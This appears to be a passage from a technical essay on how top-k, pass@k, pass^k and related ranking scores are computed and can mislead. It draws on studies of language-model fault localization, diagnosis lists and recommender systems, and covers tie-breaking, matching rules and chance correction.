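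The same table uses a third scoring method for the general-purpose models of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often named several lines and explained their reasoning, which made it hard to extract one answer automatically, so Yao and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the faulty line appeared anywhere in it. GPT-4's "pass@1" of 77.9% is therefore the hit rate of an unordered list of unknown length, and its pass@5 of 93.9% is the chance that at least one of five such lists contains the line. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are higher than the models' true performance. They make GPT-4 look almost equal to LiK at k = 5, although a user would have had to search five long replies from GPT-4 to find what LiK gave in one line.

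*Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to explain 34 bugs, collected five answers per bug through repeated attempts, and graded every answer by hand. Its headline score was pass@5, which gives a bug 1 if any of the five answers is correct and 0 otherwise. As with a ranked list, the reader may still have to search the five answers for a correct one. The paper also reported avg@5, the share of all answers that were correct, which is the same as pass@1.

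For the 15 bugs that appeared when the circuits ran in simulation, GPT-3.5 explained seven correctly at least once in five attempts (a pass@5 of 46.7%), but only 11 of its 75 answers were correct (an avg@5 of 14.7%). Most of its explanations were wrong even for those seven bugs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both had a pass@5 of 93.3%, with averages of 80.0% and 84.0%. The reasoning model o3-mini had a pass@5 of 100% and an average of 86.7%. An engineer who asked o3-mini once about each bug would have received a wrong or incomplete explanation for about one bug in eight. With all five explanations, the engineer would still have had no automatic test to pick out a correct one.

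### When every run produces a new list

Ranked lists and repeated attempts can occur together. A language model asked for the five most suspicious lines of code may list a different five the next time, or the same five in another order. Both the list and the correct line's position in it are then uncertain.

Suppose a model writes ten five-line lists for the 20-line function. The faulty line appears in eight lists and comes first in three, so the average top-5 success is 80% and the average top-1 accuracy is 30%. These figures estimate how likely a single run is to succeed on this bug, and averaging each of them over all bugs gives the model's expected success rate at that k.

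Pass@k can also be applied to whole lists, counting each list as one attempt. Only two of these ten lists missed, so any three include at least one hit, and pass@3 is 100%. That result is valid, but a programmer may have to read 15 entries to find the hit, so a paper that reported it as top-5 success would overstate the model's performance. Methods that merge several lists into one, for instance by voting, call for the same caution because each merged list takes several runs to produce.

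Some methods pool several lists to get a large number of candidates. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), a study of how to get more varied writing from models, does this in one of its baselines. To collect n responses from calls that return k each, the baseline makes n/k calls, rounded up. Twenty responses in lists of five therefore come from only four independent calls. Counting them as 20 attempts in the pass@k formula would treat responses from the same call as independent when they aren't.

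Someone who depends on a tool every day may care less about its average than about whether it works every time. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on customer service tasks, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the probability that all k independent attempts succeed. With c successes in n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks. This is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. At k = 1 it equals pass@k. After that, pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls.

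For the model with hits in eight of ten lists, the chance that three lists in a row all contain the faulty line is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 46.7%. Cubing the observed rate of 80% gives 51.2%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that cubing the rate amounts to sampling the observed runs with replacement, as the plug-in formula for pass@k does, but here the bias makes the score too high on average.

The two measures can rank models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) ran agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, an agent using a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once and none all eight times. An agent using Claude Opus completed 17 at least once and six every time. Gemini therefore led on pass@8, by 76% to 68%, while Opus led on pass^8, by 24% to 0%. The pass@8 difference is only two tasks, smaller than the six-task difference in pass^8. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests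 agents on multi-stage data analysis, found a similar gap between the two measures for a single model. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts for 54.2% of tasks, and in all three for 31.2%.

*Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) uses a measure between these extremes, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen fraction of the k attempts to succeed. With k = 5 and a fraction of 0.6, at least three have to be correct. For ranked suggestions, an attempt would be a complete list, and success would mean that the correct line was among its first few entries. The score would need separate numbers for how many lists the model writes and how far down each list the reader looks, because using k for both would make it impossible to interpret.

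All of this requires more than one run per problem, which is too expensive for many studies. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) looks for the faulty stage in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It repeated its own language model checks on 150 cases, and 95–97% of the verdicts agreed across three runs. It did not repeat the runs of the agents it compared them with because of the cost, so how much the agents' results vary is unknown.

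A single run can put models in the wrong order, especially when their scores are close. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each question in four mathematics contests, then used many ranking methods to rank the models again from one run per question. Even the best methods put roughly 7% to 11% of the pairs of models in the opposite order from the ranking based on all 80 runs. The study used single answers to 30 questions per contest, but a top-k success rate from one list per bug has the same weakness whenever the model would write a different list next time.

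## When a list counts as a success

Line 11 is the only faulty line in the 20-line function, so a list either contains the bug or doesn't. But Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, report that 76% of real bug fixes span several statements. Researchers who score lists for such bugs must decide how much of the bug a list has to contain, whether naming the right function is enough, and what to do when a model returns no list.

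### Bugs with several faulty lines

Suppose lines 4, 11 and 12 are all faulty, and the model again lists lines 14, 6, 11, 17 and 3. Line 11 is the only faulty line in the top five. The list scores 1 if any faulty line is enough, 0 if it must contain all three, and 1/3 if the score is the share of faulty lines found.

Pearson and colleagues used the any-line rule, the all-lines rule and a compromise that requires half of the faulty statements. The compromise would require two lines here, so the list would again score 0. They used several rules because an experienced developer, a novice and an automatic repair tool may need to see different amounts of a bug. Their results were broadly consistent under all three, which is reassuring about which techniques are better but doesn't establish which score to believe.

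The any-line rule is easier to satisfy when a bug has more faulty lines. Five lines picked at random from 20 include the faulty line of a one-line bug 25% of the time, but they include at least one line of a three-line bug 60% of the time. They include all three lines less than 1% of the time. Under the all-lines rule, no list can succeed at k = 5 on a bug with six faulty lines. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* used an even stricter rule that also counted an answer as wrong if it included extra lines.

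The gap between the rules can be large. In *Gan Jiang: A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their system on simulated mixtures of two or three crystals. It found 64.77% of a sample's crystal structures on average, but found the complete set, with nothing extra, for only 22.80% of samples.

*Where's the Bug?* uses a share rule for functions with at least two faulty lines, because top-k success requires only one hit. It calls the score precision at k, or P@k, and describes it as the percentage of true buggy lines in the top k. The formula in its appendix is slightly different:

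P@k = (faulty lines among the first k) / min(k, faulty lines in the function)

This score is the number of faulty lines in the top k divided by either k or the total number of faulty lines in the function, whichever is smaller. For a three-line bug, one hit in the top two scores 1/2, and one hit in the top five scores 1/3.

| Ranking, on functions with several faulty lines | P@2 | P@3 | P@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
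| Random order | 0.201 | 0.231 | 0.297 |
| GPT-4o | 0.218 | 0.288 | 0.359 |
| The study's trained probe | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.367 |

Every function in this test has at least two faulty lines, so the random P@2 of 0.201 means that about a fifth of the lines in an average function are faulty. GPT-4o barely beat the random score. The probe did clearly better at k = 2, where it led GPT-4o by 7.1 points, but its lead shrank to 0.8 points at k = 5.

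None of these figures is a top-k success rate. GPT-4o's P@2 of 0.218 means that the first two lines it listed included 0.436 faulty lines on average. Its top-2 success rate under the any-line rule could be anywhere from 21.8%, if the faulty lines always came in pairs, to 43.6%, if they always came singly.

*Detect-Localize-Repair* (Bui, Wang and Hoi, 2022) uses MRR for bugs with one faulty line and mean average precision for bugs with several. Average precision takes the share of lines ranked so far that are faulty at each rank where a faulty line appears, then averages those shares over the bug's faulty lines. Unlike reciprocal rank, it also depends on where the faulty lines after the first one are ranked.

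Some bugs have no faulty line. In 30% of cases, according to Pearson and colleagues, the fix only adds missing code. Often the new code could go in several places. In one bug from a JavaScript compiler, the missing check would have worked equally well before, between or after two existing checks. Pearson and colleagues worked out the acceptable places by hand for every such bug and counted any of them as correct. This is easier to defend than the any-line rule for a three-line bug, because the places are alternatives, whereas all three faulty lines need to change. A study that accepts only the place the original developer chose will count some useful suggestions as misses.

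### File, function or line

A list can name the right file but the wrong line. In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for automatic repair tools, which rank suspicious lines and then try changing them. They ran a standard coverage-based technique on the 395 real Java bugs in Defects4J and scored each list at three levels: whether any of its lines was in a faulty file, in a faulty method (a Java function), or on a faulty line.

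| What the list had to identify | In first place | Among the first 10 lines | Anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 173 bugs (43.8%) | 244 (61.8%) | 344 (87.1%) |
| Method | 102 (25.8%) | 184 (46.6%) | 268 (67.8%) |
| Line | 45 (11.4%) | 140 (35.4%) | 263 (66.6%) |

For the same output, the first suggestion was right almost four times as often at file level as at line level. Which level to score at depends on how the suggestions will be used. Most of the repair tools that Liu and colleagues reviewed needed the location of the faulty line. One of them, HDRepair, had been tested on the assumption that the faulty method was already known, which gave it an advantage over tools that had to search the whole program.

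Two file-level scores may also measure different things. In this study, the first ten lines could all come from one file. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report a top-10 rate for ten different files, which gives the system more chances to succeed and the programmer far more to read.

Diagnoses have levels too, and *H-DDx* (2025) uses the four in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. Influenza and pneumonia are different categories in the same section of the chapter on respiratory diseases. If a patient has influenza and the list has pneumonia but not influenza, the list is right at the section level but wrong at the category level. *H-DDx* gives partial credit for near misses like this, which a yes-or-no score can't do.

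### Short, empty and invalid lists

When a system returns nothing for a problem, researchers can drop the problem, score it 0, or assume that the user would search at random. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* shows how much this choice matters. The study used 500 programs, each with one artificial fault, in Dafny, a language in which programmers write down what their code should do and a verifier tries to prove that it does. CNTM ranks lines using the verifier's examples of how the program can fail. SNAP compares what happens inside the program in passing and failing tests. The study also prompted a language model, qwen3-coder-next, and included a random ordering of the lines in the Dafny method that failed verification.

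| Method | Faulty line anywhere in list | Empty list | Top-5, all 500 programs | Top-5, 297 programs without empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNTM | 84.0% | 1.4% | 78% | 83% |
| SNAP | 47.0% | 39.2% | 32% | 53% |
| Language model | 72.6% | 1.0% | 68% | not reported |
| Random order | 95.4% | 1.0% | 35% | 39% |

SNAP's top-5 rate rises from 32% to 53% when the comparison leaves out programs with an empty list, though its number of hits hardly changes, from about 160 to about 157. Most of SNAP's empty lists arose because its prototype test generator produced valid tests for only 387 of the programs. The 53% is therefore a fair estimate of how well SNAP ranks lines when it produces a list, and a better test generator might let it do so more often. For someone choosing a tool today, the 32% is more useful because it includes the programs for which SNAP returns an empty list.

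The language model rarely returned an empty list, so nearly all its failures were lists that left out the faulty line. But its prompt included an instruction to prefer shorter lists, and its top-5 rate might have been higher with an instruction to return five lines.

It makes more sense to assume a random search when measuring inspection effort. The Dafny study measures this effort with a score called EXAM, which is r/(N − 1), where N is the number of lines to search and r is the number of correct lines that the programmer reads before reaching the faulty one. If the list leaves out the faulty line, the study assumes that the programmer reads the whole list and then searches the remaining lines in random order, so the faulty line is, on average, halfway through the remainder. Pearson and colleagues make the same assumption. If a technique ranks 900 of 1,000 statements and misses the faulty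 one, they give that statement a rank of 950.

In the 20-line function, an empty list has an EXAM score of 0.5. A list of five wrong lines scores 12/19, or 0.63, which is worse because the programmer wastes time checking those lines. Both lists have a top-5 success of 0. If top-5 success also assumed random search, the empty list would score 25%, the chance level, even though it gives no help.

EXAM also depends on whether N counts the lines in the whole file or only those in the failing method. On the 297 programs without empty lists, SNAP did worse than the random ordering over the whole file (0.212 against 0.186; lower is better) but better within the method (0.359 against 0.479). The random ordering already started in the right method, which helps a lot in a long file but not when the search covers only that method.

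Cao and colleagues count every missing, empty or invalid answer as 0 and keep it in the denominator. They separately report coverage, the share of samples with at least one valid answer. One of their tests on simulated mixtures shows why both numbers are necessary. The researchers used the known chemical composition to filter the answers of an older neural network, S-CNN, which left only 43.17% of samples with an answer. S-CNN's precision, the share of its proposed structures that were right, was 42.46% with the empty answers counted as 0. Leaving those samples out would raise it to 98.4%, above the 94.97% of Cao and colleagues' own system, which answered every time.

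### Matching answers in free text

A language model may miscount lines, so *Where's the Bug?* asks for the text of each suspicious line as well as its number. Diagnoses are harder to check because the same disease can have several names.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, gave 23 models 625 difficult cases from medical publications and asked for ten diagnoses in order of likelihood. They matched the answers in two ways. The first converts each diagnosis to a code in ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, and requires the codes to be identical. The second uses a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts a match if the similarity is at least 0.85. Some patients had more than one disease, so Wei and colleagues also scored the lists both for the main diagnosis and for the complete set. These are the top-10 success rates for Gemini-2.5-Pro:

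| What the list had to contain | Same ICD-11 code | Similarity of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| All diagnoses | 47.8% | 39.4% |

All four scores describe the same lists. The matching rule can also change how models compare. For the main diagnosis, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o scored almost the same when matched by code, at 56.5% and 55.7%, but GPT-4o scored 8.4 points higher when matched by similarity.

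A rule that sounds strict may be easy to satisfy. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether language models find marked errors in a text more often when they can see its source. When a small model judged whether each complaint identified the error, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. The study's "strict" rule gave credit for any complaint that quoted text overlapping with the error. Under that rule, the models scored 95% without the source and 92% with it. They quoted heavily when they lacked the source, and the rule didn't require them to say what was wrong.

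Many medical studies now use a language model to judge whether a suggested diagnosis is correct, but they give it different instructions. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) accepts synonyms but rejects "uveitis", a general term for inflammation inside the eye, when the correct diagnosis is the more specific "sarcoid panuveitis". *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) counts two diagnoses as similar if one is a more specific form of the other, so the same answer would pass. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* also accepts a broader category related to the correct diagnosis. A broad answer may be enough to refer a patient to the right specialist but not enough to choose a treatment. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both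 exact and approximate top-k accuracy, so readers can choose between them.

People also disagree about whether a suggestion matches the correct answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, the two main human scorers gave the same score in only 72 of 100 cases.

A lenient judge inflates scores more as k grows, just as weak tests do with repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect diagnoses and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, with independent errors. Suppose also that a model's true top-1 accuracy is 40%, its true top-10 success rate is 60%, and each list has at most one correct entry. Measured top-1 accuracy would be 39.8%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Measured top-10 success would be 68.2%, because a list of ten wrong diagnoses has a 26% chance of at least one false match. A judge that looks accurate on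 single answers can therefore inflate the scores of long lists. Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that wrongly accepts one disease may also accept similar ones, and the inflation would then grow more slowly with k.

The calculation best fits *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), because its judge gives a separate verdict on every diagnosis in the list. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), the judge receives the whole list and returns only the rank of the first match, or "No". Each list gets one verdict, but a longer list still contains more near misses that the judge might accept.

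There is some evidence that judges err on the lenient side. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person checked 300 of a judge's verdicts on whether a generated text gave a patient a particular diagnosis. Of the 51 positive verdicts, 19 were wrong, and 15 of those 19 were based only on symptoms. The judge missed no real diagnosis. The texts were not ranked lists, but the same leniency would raise top-k scores.

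Other checks have gone better. In *EarlyDx* (2026), the judge pairs each predicted diagnosis with at most one true diagnosis and counts the pairs. A second model reached the same count in 89.7% of cases, and a manual review agreed with the judge in 94 of 100. The manual review is stronger evidence because two models may accept the same loose matches.

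## How ties are broken

When two candidates have the same score, a tie-breaking rule decides which comes first. In the softmax function from *SemLoc*, a coverage-based technique gives six lines, including the faulty one, the same top score, so the faulty line can rank anywhere from first to sixth. The technique's top-5 success is 0 if the rule puts the faulty line sixth and 1 otherwise. This rule often appears only in a study's code.

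### Why scores tie

Coverage-based techniques know very little about each line. One of the best known, Ochiai, gives a line the score

f / √(F × (f + p))

where F is the total number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that run the line, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. In the softmax function, F, f and p are all 2 for lines 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so each of these lines scores 2/√8, or 0.71. The other coverage formulas that Rezaalipour and Furia describe combine the same kinds of counts in different ways, so they produce the same tie.

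More tests break ties only if they run different lines. With an empty input, the softmax function returns at line 3, so a test of that case runs line 2 but none of lines 4 to 8. The test passes, which lowers line 2's score to 0.63 and leaves lines 4 to 8 tied. Tests can't separate those lines by coverage unless the function crashes partway through, because any run that reaches line 4 continues to line 8.

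Other scores tie because they can take only a few values. Rezaalipour and Furia also study a technique that scores each line of code by how close its function was to a crash, so all lines in the same function tie. *Hashing as Tie-Aware Learning to Rank* (He, Cakir and colleagues, 2017) discusses image search systems that reduce each image to a short string of bits and rank images by how many bits differ from the query's. A 16-bit string allows only 17 different distances, however many images there are. Similarly, if six model runs each give a line one vote or none, its total can take only seven values.

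### Where to put the correct line

Let a be the number of candidates that score higher than the correct one, and let t be the number that share its score, including the correct one. The correct candidate can then have any rank from a + 1 to a + t.

In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) examined code for two tasks on databases of linked facts: predicting missing links and matching entries across databases. They found four definitions of rank in use. When a candidates score higher than the correct one and t candidates, including the correct one, share its score, the optimistic rank is a + 1 and the pessimistic rank is a + t. The realistic rank is the average of the two, a + (t + 1)/2. The fourth definition uses the position where the sorting program puts the correct candidate, which can depend on the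 order of the input. Of the implementations they cite as examples, 14 used the sorting program's order, eight the optimistic rank, three the realistic rank and two the pessimistic rank.

A further option is to order tied candidates at random and calculate the expected score. If a is less than k, the higher-scoring candidates leave k − a places in the top k, and the correct candidate is equally likely to take any of the t places in its block. Its expected top-k success is therefore

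max(0, min(t, k − a)) / t

For the softmax function, a is 0 and t is 6. The table also includes ordering by line number, which puts the faulty line, line 5, behind lines 2 and 4.

| Rule | Rank of line 5 | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Average rank | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Random order, expected score | 1 to 6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.408 |
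| Line number | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |

Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the average rank. The best-case rank unfairly favors a model that gives many candidates the same score, and a model that gave every candidate the same score would appear perfect. They consider the worst-case rank too conservative, and the sorting program's order may not be reproducible.

Their argument works well for the mean rank, the measure they go on to develop, because random ordering would give the same average rank in the long run. It works less well for top-k success. Line 5 has an even chance of being in the top three, but its average rank of 3.5 counts as a certain miss at k = 3 and a certain hit at k = 5. Using the average rank also understates the reciprocal rank. The average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 is 0.408, whereas 1/3.5 is 0.286, because moving up from second to first adds far more than moving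 down from second to third takes away.

Calculating the expected score avoids both problems, and it doesn't require listing every possible order, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten tied candidates. *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008) gives formulas for the average over all orders for six measures, including recall and reciprocal rank. With one correct candidate, the recall formula matches the one for top-k success above. On 28,043 web search queries, the extra computing time was negligible for most of the measures and about 25% for reciprocal rank.

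For reciprocal rank, they find the share of orders in which the first correct candidate appears at each position. This is the share in which every earlier candidate is wrong, minus the share in which the candidate at that position is wrong too. The paper's text describes this subtraction, but its printed formula leaves it out. Without it, the softmax function would get a reciprocal rank of 1.45, which is impossible because the maximum is 1.

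A tie block can also contain several correct lines. Suppose that r of the t tied lines are faulty, none of the higher-scoring lines is, and m of the tied lines fit into the top k. The chance that at least one faulty line is among them is

1 − C(t − r, m) / C(t, m)

This is the pass@k formula, which is valid here because the order within the tie block is random. If lines 5 and 6 of the softmax function were both faulty, the expected top-3 success rate would be 1 − 4/20, or 80%.

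### Counting a tie as a miss

*SemLoc* assumes the worst case, ranking the faulty line last among the lines tied with it, so that a method cannot gain from ties. Yang and colleagues tested it on 809 real Python bugs, all inside an expression, such as a wrong operator or number. In 185 of the programs (22.9%), the faulty line's tie block contains at least half of the lines the tests run. The language-model figures below are averages over four models.

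| Method | Top-1, all 809 | Top-5, all 809 | Top-1, 185 tied | Top-5, 185 tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 15.7% | 62.7% | 2.2% | 44.9% |
| Language model, function only | 50.0% | 55.7% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Language model, function and test results | 82.0% | 96.0% | 87.2% | 97.7% |

The worst-case rule lowers Ochiai's scores, but it can't explain the whole gap. If a program fails at top-1 under this rule, either a wrong line scores higher, so its expected success under random tie-breaking is 0, or at least two lines tie for first, so its expected success is at most 1/2. Random tie-breaking could therefore raise Ochiai's top-1 accuracy on the 185 tied programs to at most 51.1%, well below the 87.2% of the language models that saw the test results. Across all 809 programs the limit is 57.9%, which is higher than the 50.0% of the models that saw only the function. The published figures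 therefore don't show whether Ochiai or the function-only models would be ahead at top-1 under random tie-breaking.

The rule matters even more for delta debugging, which removes statements from a program as long as every failing test still fails and every passing test still passes. Yang and colleagues rank all the remaining statements as tied. On average 12.9 remain, so a typical tie counts as a miss at k = 5 even if it includes the faulty line. The method's top-5 rate of 12.0% is therefore a poor measure of how often it narrowed the search to the right part of the function.

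*SemLoc* tries to break ties by asking a language model what should be true of the values in the program, turning the answers into checks and running the tests again. It then scores each check with the Ochiai formula, counting the tests that violate the check instead of the tests that run a line. For the softmax function, one check requires the shifted values on line 5 to be zero or less. All four tests violate it, so it scores 0.71. Another requires every output to be between 0 and 1. Only the two failing tests violate it, so it scores 1.

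It is hard to tell from a bad output where the error began, so *SemLoc* passes only 0.3 of the second score to the return lines. It passes 0.6 of the first score to line 5, which therefore ranks above them, 0.42 to 0.30. Using this evidence alone, *SemLoc* ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of the 185 tied programs, compared with 2.2% for Ochiai. The complete system, which also uses the language model's own list of suspects, had a top-1 accuracy of 81.4% on all 809 bugs, about the same as giving the model the test results and asking it for five lines.

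### Votes and line numbers

FLAME, a system for finding mistakes in students' programs, ranks lines by combining votes from several models and puts the earlier line first when two tie. In *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three models mark the faulty lines in each program twice, giving six sets of marks. Each set counts as one vote, split equally among the marked lines, so a line marked alone gets a full vote and a line marked with three others gets a quarter.

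Suppose for the 20-line function, two sets mark only line 14, two mark only line 11, one marks both, and one marks only line 6. Lines 11 and 14 each have 2.5 votes, and line 11 ranks first because its number is lower. The bug is on line 11, so this counts as a top-1 success, but the same votes would count as a failure if the bug were on line 14.

On 1,500 short C programs, FLAME's top-1 accuracy was 62.7% with voting, while the best of its three models reached 52.7% alone. When every marked line got a full vote instead of a share of one, top-1 accuracy fell to 60.8%, although top-10 success hardly changed (87.1% against 87.3%). According to the paper, this is because shared votes put the faulty lines higher in the list. Full votes are also more likely to tie, and ties are broken by line number, so some of the difference may come from tie-breaking, but the study doesn't report how often ties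 occurred.

Breaking ties by line number is repeatable and doesn't use the correct answer, so it is much safer than a rule that favors the correct line. It can still change the score for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ranking. Cabanac, Hubert and colleagues give an example from document search in *Tie-breaking Bias*, where a system replaces one relevant document with an equally relevant one. The system's score improves only because the new document's name puts it ahead in a tie.

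### When the correct answer wins every tie

Some evaluations of recommender systems have ranked the correct answer first among tied items. In a common test, the program takes one item that a person chose, adds a sample of other items and checks whether the system ranks the chosen item near the top. If the program stores the chosen item first and its sorting method keeps tied items in their original order, the chosen item ranks first in every tie. A system that gives all the items the same score would then have a top-1 accuracy of 100%.

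Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, measured the effect of tie-breaking with simple scores built for the purpose. One ranks 31 beauty products by how well they match a user's history on three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a product is fragrance-free. Three such attributes have only eight combinations, so ties are inevitable. On 30,000 test cases, ranking the correct product first in any tie gave a top-10 success rate of 99.97%. Ordering tied products by a fixed scrambling of user and product numbers gave 35.26%, barely above the 32.3% (10/31) expected from guessing. The success rate of a similar score for films fell from 93.90% to 43.58%, while that of a ranking by popularity, where ties rarely affected the correct film's rank, hardly changed.

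The same problem had already affected published research. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, retrained five systems that recommend items to groups, such as a film for several friends. They then scored each system's output twice, with the original evaluation code and with the expected score under random tie-breaking. These are the results for group recommendations on CAMRa2011, one of their two datasets:

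| System | Top-1, original | Top-1, random ties | Top-10, original | Top-10, random ties | Average number of items tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsRec | 22.3% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 1.0 |
| ITR | 60.6% | 14.2% | 81.5% | 80.8% | 5.3 |
| AlignGroup | 74.0% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 8.6 |
| DGGVAE | 93.2% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 59.1% | 18.2 |
| DHMAE | 97.8% | 0.02% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 5,524 |

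DHMAE ranked the full catalog and the other four models ranked 101 items, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs. Among those four, random tie-breaking exactly reversed the top-1 order. ConsRec, which almost never had a tie for first place, went from last to first. The top-10 scores changed less when the ties were small, because five tied items at the top of the list stay within the first ten in any order.

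The ties came from an extra step in the code that squeezed every score into the range from 0 to 1. At the precision the programs used, raw scores of 20 and 30 both become exactly 1. When Ma and Cheng removed the step and retrained the affected systems, ITR, AlignGroup and DGGVAE had top-1 accuracies between 21.3% and 22.7%, close to ConsRec and to an older system, CubeRec, at 22.5%. Most of the apparent progress on this test had come from the ties. On the other dataset, however, removing the step lowered ConsRec's top-1 accuracy under random tie-breaking from 61.5% to 49.0%, perhaps because the step had made training more stable.

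Guo and colleagues recommend shuffling the candidates before sorting them and checking that the score stays the same. This test would have caught the error. They also suggest reporting how often a group of tied candidates crosses the top-k boundary, since only those ties can change a top-k success rate.

### Written lists hide their ties

A language model that writes a list of five lines has to put one first, even if it has no reason to prefer it. The list therefore never contains a tie, and its score doesn't show whether the order reflects a real preference or an arbitrary choice.

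The worst-case rule favors written lists because they have no ties. Suppose that a coverage-based technique and a language model have both narrowed the softmax bug to the same six lines and can't narrow it further. The technique gives the six lines equal scores, so the rule places the buggy line sixth and the technique's top-5 success is 0. The model lists five of the lines in an arbitrary order and succeeds five times out of six. With random tie-breaking, both would have an expected top-5 success of 5/6, which is fairer because they narrowed the bug down equally well.

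The order of a list that a model writes may also depend on the order of the items in its prompt. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave two models a failing test and the methods it had run, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods in order. They varied only the order of the methods in the prompt. On 501 Java bugs, GPT-4o mini ranked a faulty method first 57.4% of the time when the faulty methods came first in the prompt, and 19.4% when they came last. On 207 Python bugs, the figures were about 33% and 2.6%.

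Most of the effect came from placing the faulty methods first. GPT-4o mini's top-3 success rate on the Java bugs was 70.9% with the faulty methods first, about 33% with the methods in random order, and 26.3% with the faulty methods last. In the shortest quarter of prompts, which had six methods on average, top-1 accuracy still fell from 79.0% to 43.9% when the faulty methods moved from first to last. Differences this large suggest that position sometimes outweighed the evidence in the code, as well as deciding between methods that seemed about equally likely to be faulty.

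Rafi and colleagues nearly removed the effect of order on top-1 accuracy by showing the model ten methods at a time and asking it to update its ranking after each group. Accuracy on the Java bugs was then 43.3% with the faulty methods first and 42.1% with them last. Results also varied more across three random orders than across repeated runs with one order, but they used a higher temperature for the random orders, which could account for some of the extra variation.

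Position within a program seems to matter too. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted faults in all four quarters of Java and Python programs and asked ten models to name the faulty line. Of the faults that the models found, 56% were in the first quarter and only 6% were in the last. Each share would have been about 25% if faults had been equally common and equally easy to find in every quarter. Because the models named only one line, the study can't show whether this preference extends to the rest of a ranked list.

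Repeating the request with the methods in a different order can reveal hidden ties. If two methods swap places in the model's list whenever they swap places in the prompt, the model doesn't consistently rank one above the other, and their average ranks over several orders would be roughly equal. This is harder with individual lines, because reordering the lines of a function usually changes what it does.

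## How the choice of k shapes the result

Even a list in random order sometimes has the faulty line near the top. In a program with N lines, m of them faulty, the chance level for the first k lines is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

This is the pass@k formula again, with lines in place of attempts.

| Program | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines, one faulty | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
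| 20 lines, three faulty | 15% | 40.4% | 60.1% | 89.5% |
| 500 lines, one faulty | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1% | 2% |

A top-5 success rate of 70% is impressive for the 500-line program but not for the short one with three faulty lines, where guessing gets 60.1%. To put such scores on one scale, researchers can use the correction

(S − c) / (1 − c)

where S is the score and c is the chance level. A random list scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The 70% becomes 69.7% for the long program, 60% for the short program with one faulty line, and 24.8% for the short program with three.

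The correction also helps compare results at different values of k. If a system's success rate on 20-line functions with one faulty line rises from 70% at k = 5 to 78% at k = 10, the corrected score falls from 60% to 56%, because the chance level has doubled.

Programs in a real test set differ in length, so a study has to calculate the chance level for each one and then average the results. If half the programs have 10 lines and half have 190, using the average length of 100 lines gives a top-5 chance level of 5%. The correct figure is 26.3%, nearly all of it from the short programs.

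### What the correction can and can't do

In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) propose this correction for systems that predict missing facts in a database, and call the result adjusted hits at k. They wanted scores that could be compared across databases of different sizes. They tried the same adjustment for MRR with four models on four databases, the smallest with 14 entries and the largest with 40,559. One model, TuckER, had a higher ordinary MRR on the smallest database than on the largest, but a lower one after the adjustment. They also found that the adjusted scores were slightly erratic on the smallest database.

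The lowest possible corrected score is −c/(1 − c), where c is the chance level. A system that never finds the fault scores −33% if the chance level is 25% and −151% if it is 60.1%. Negative scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

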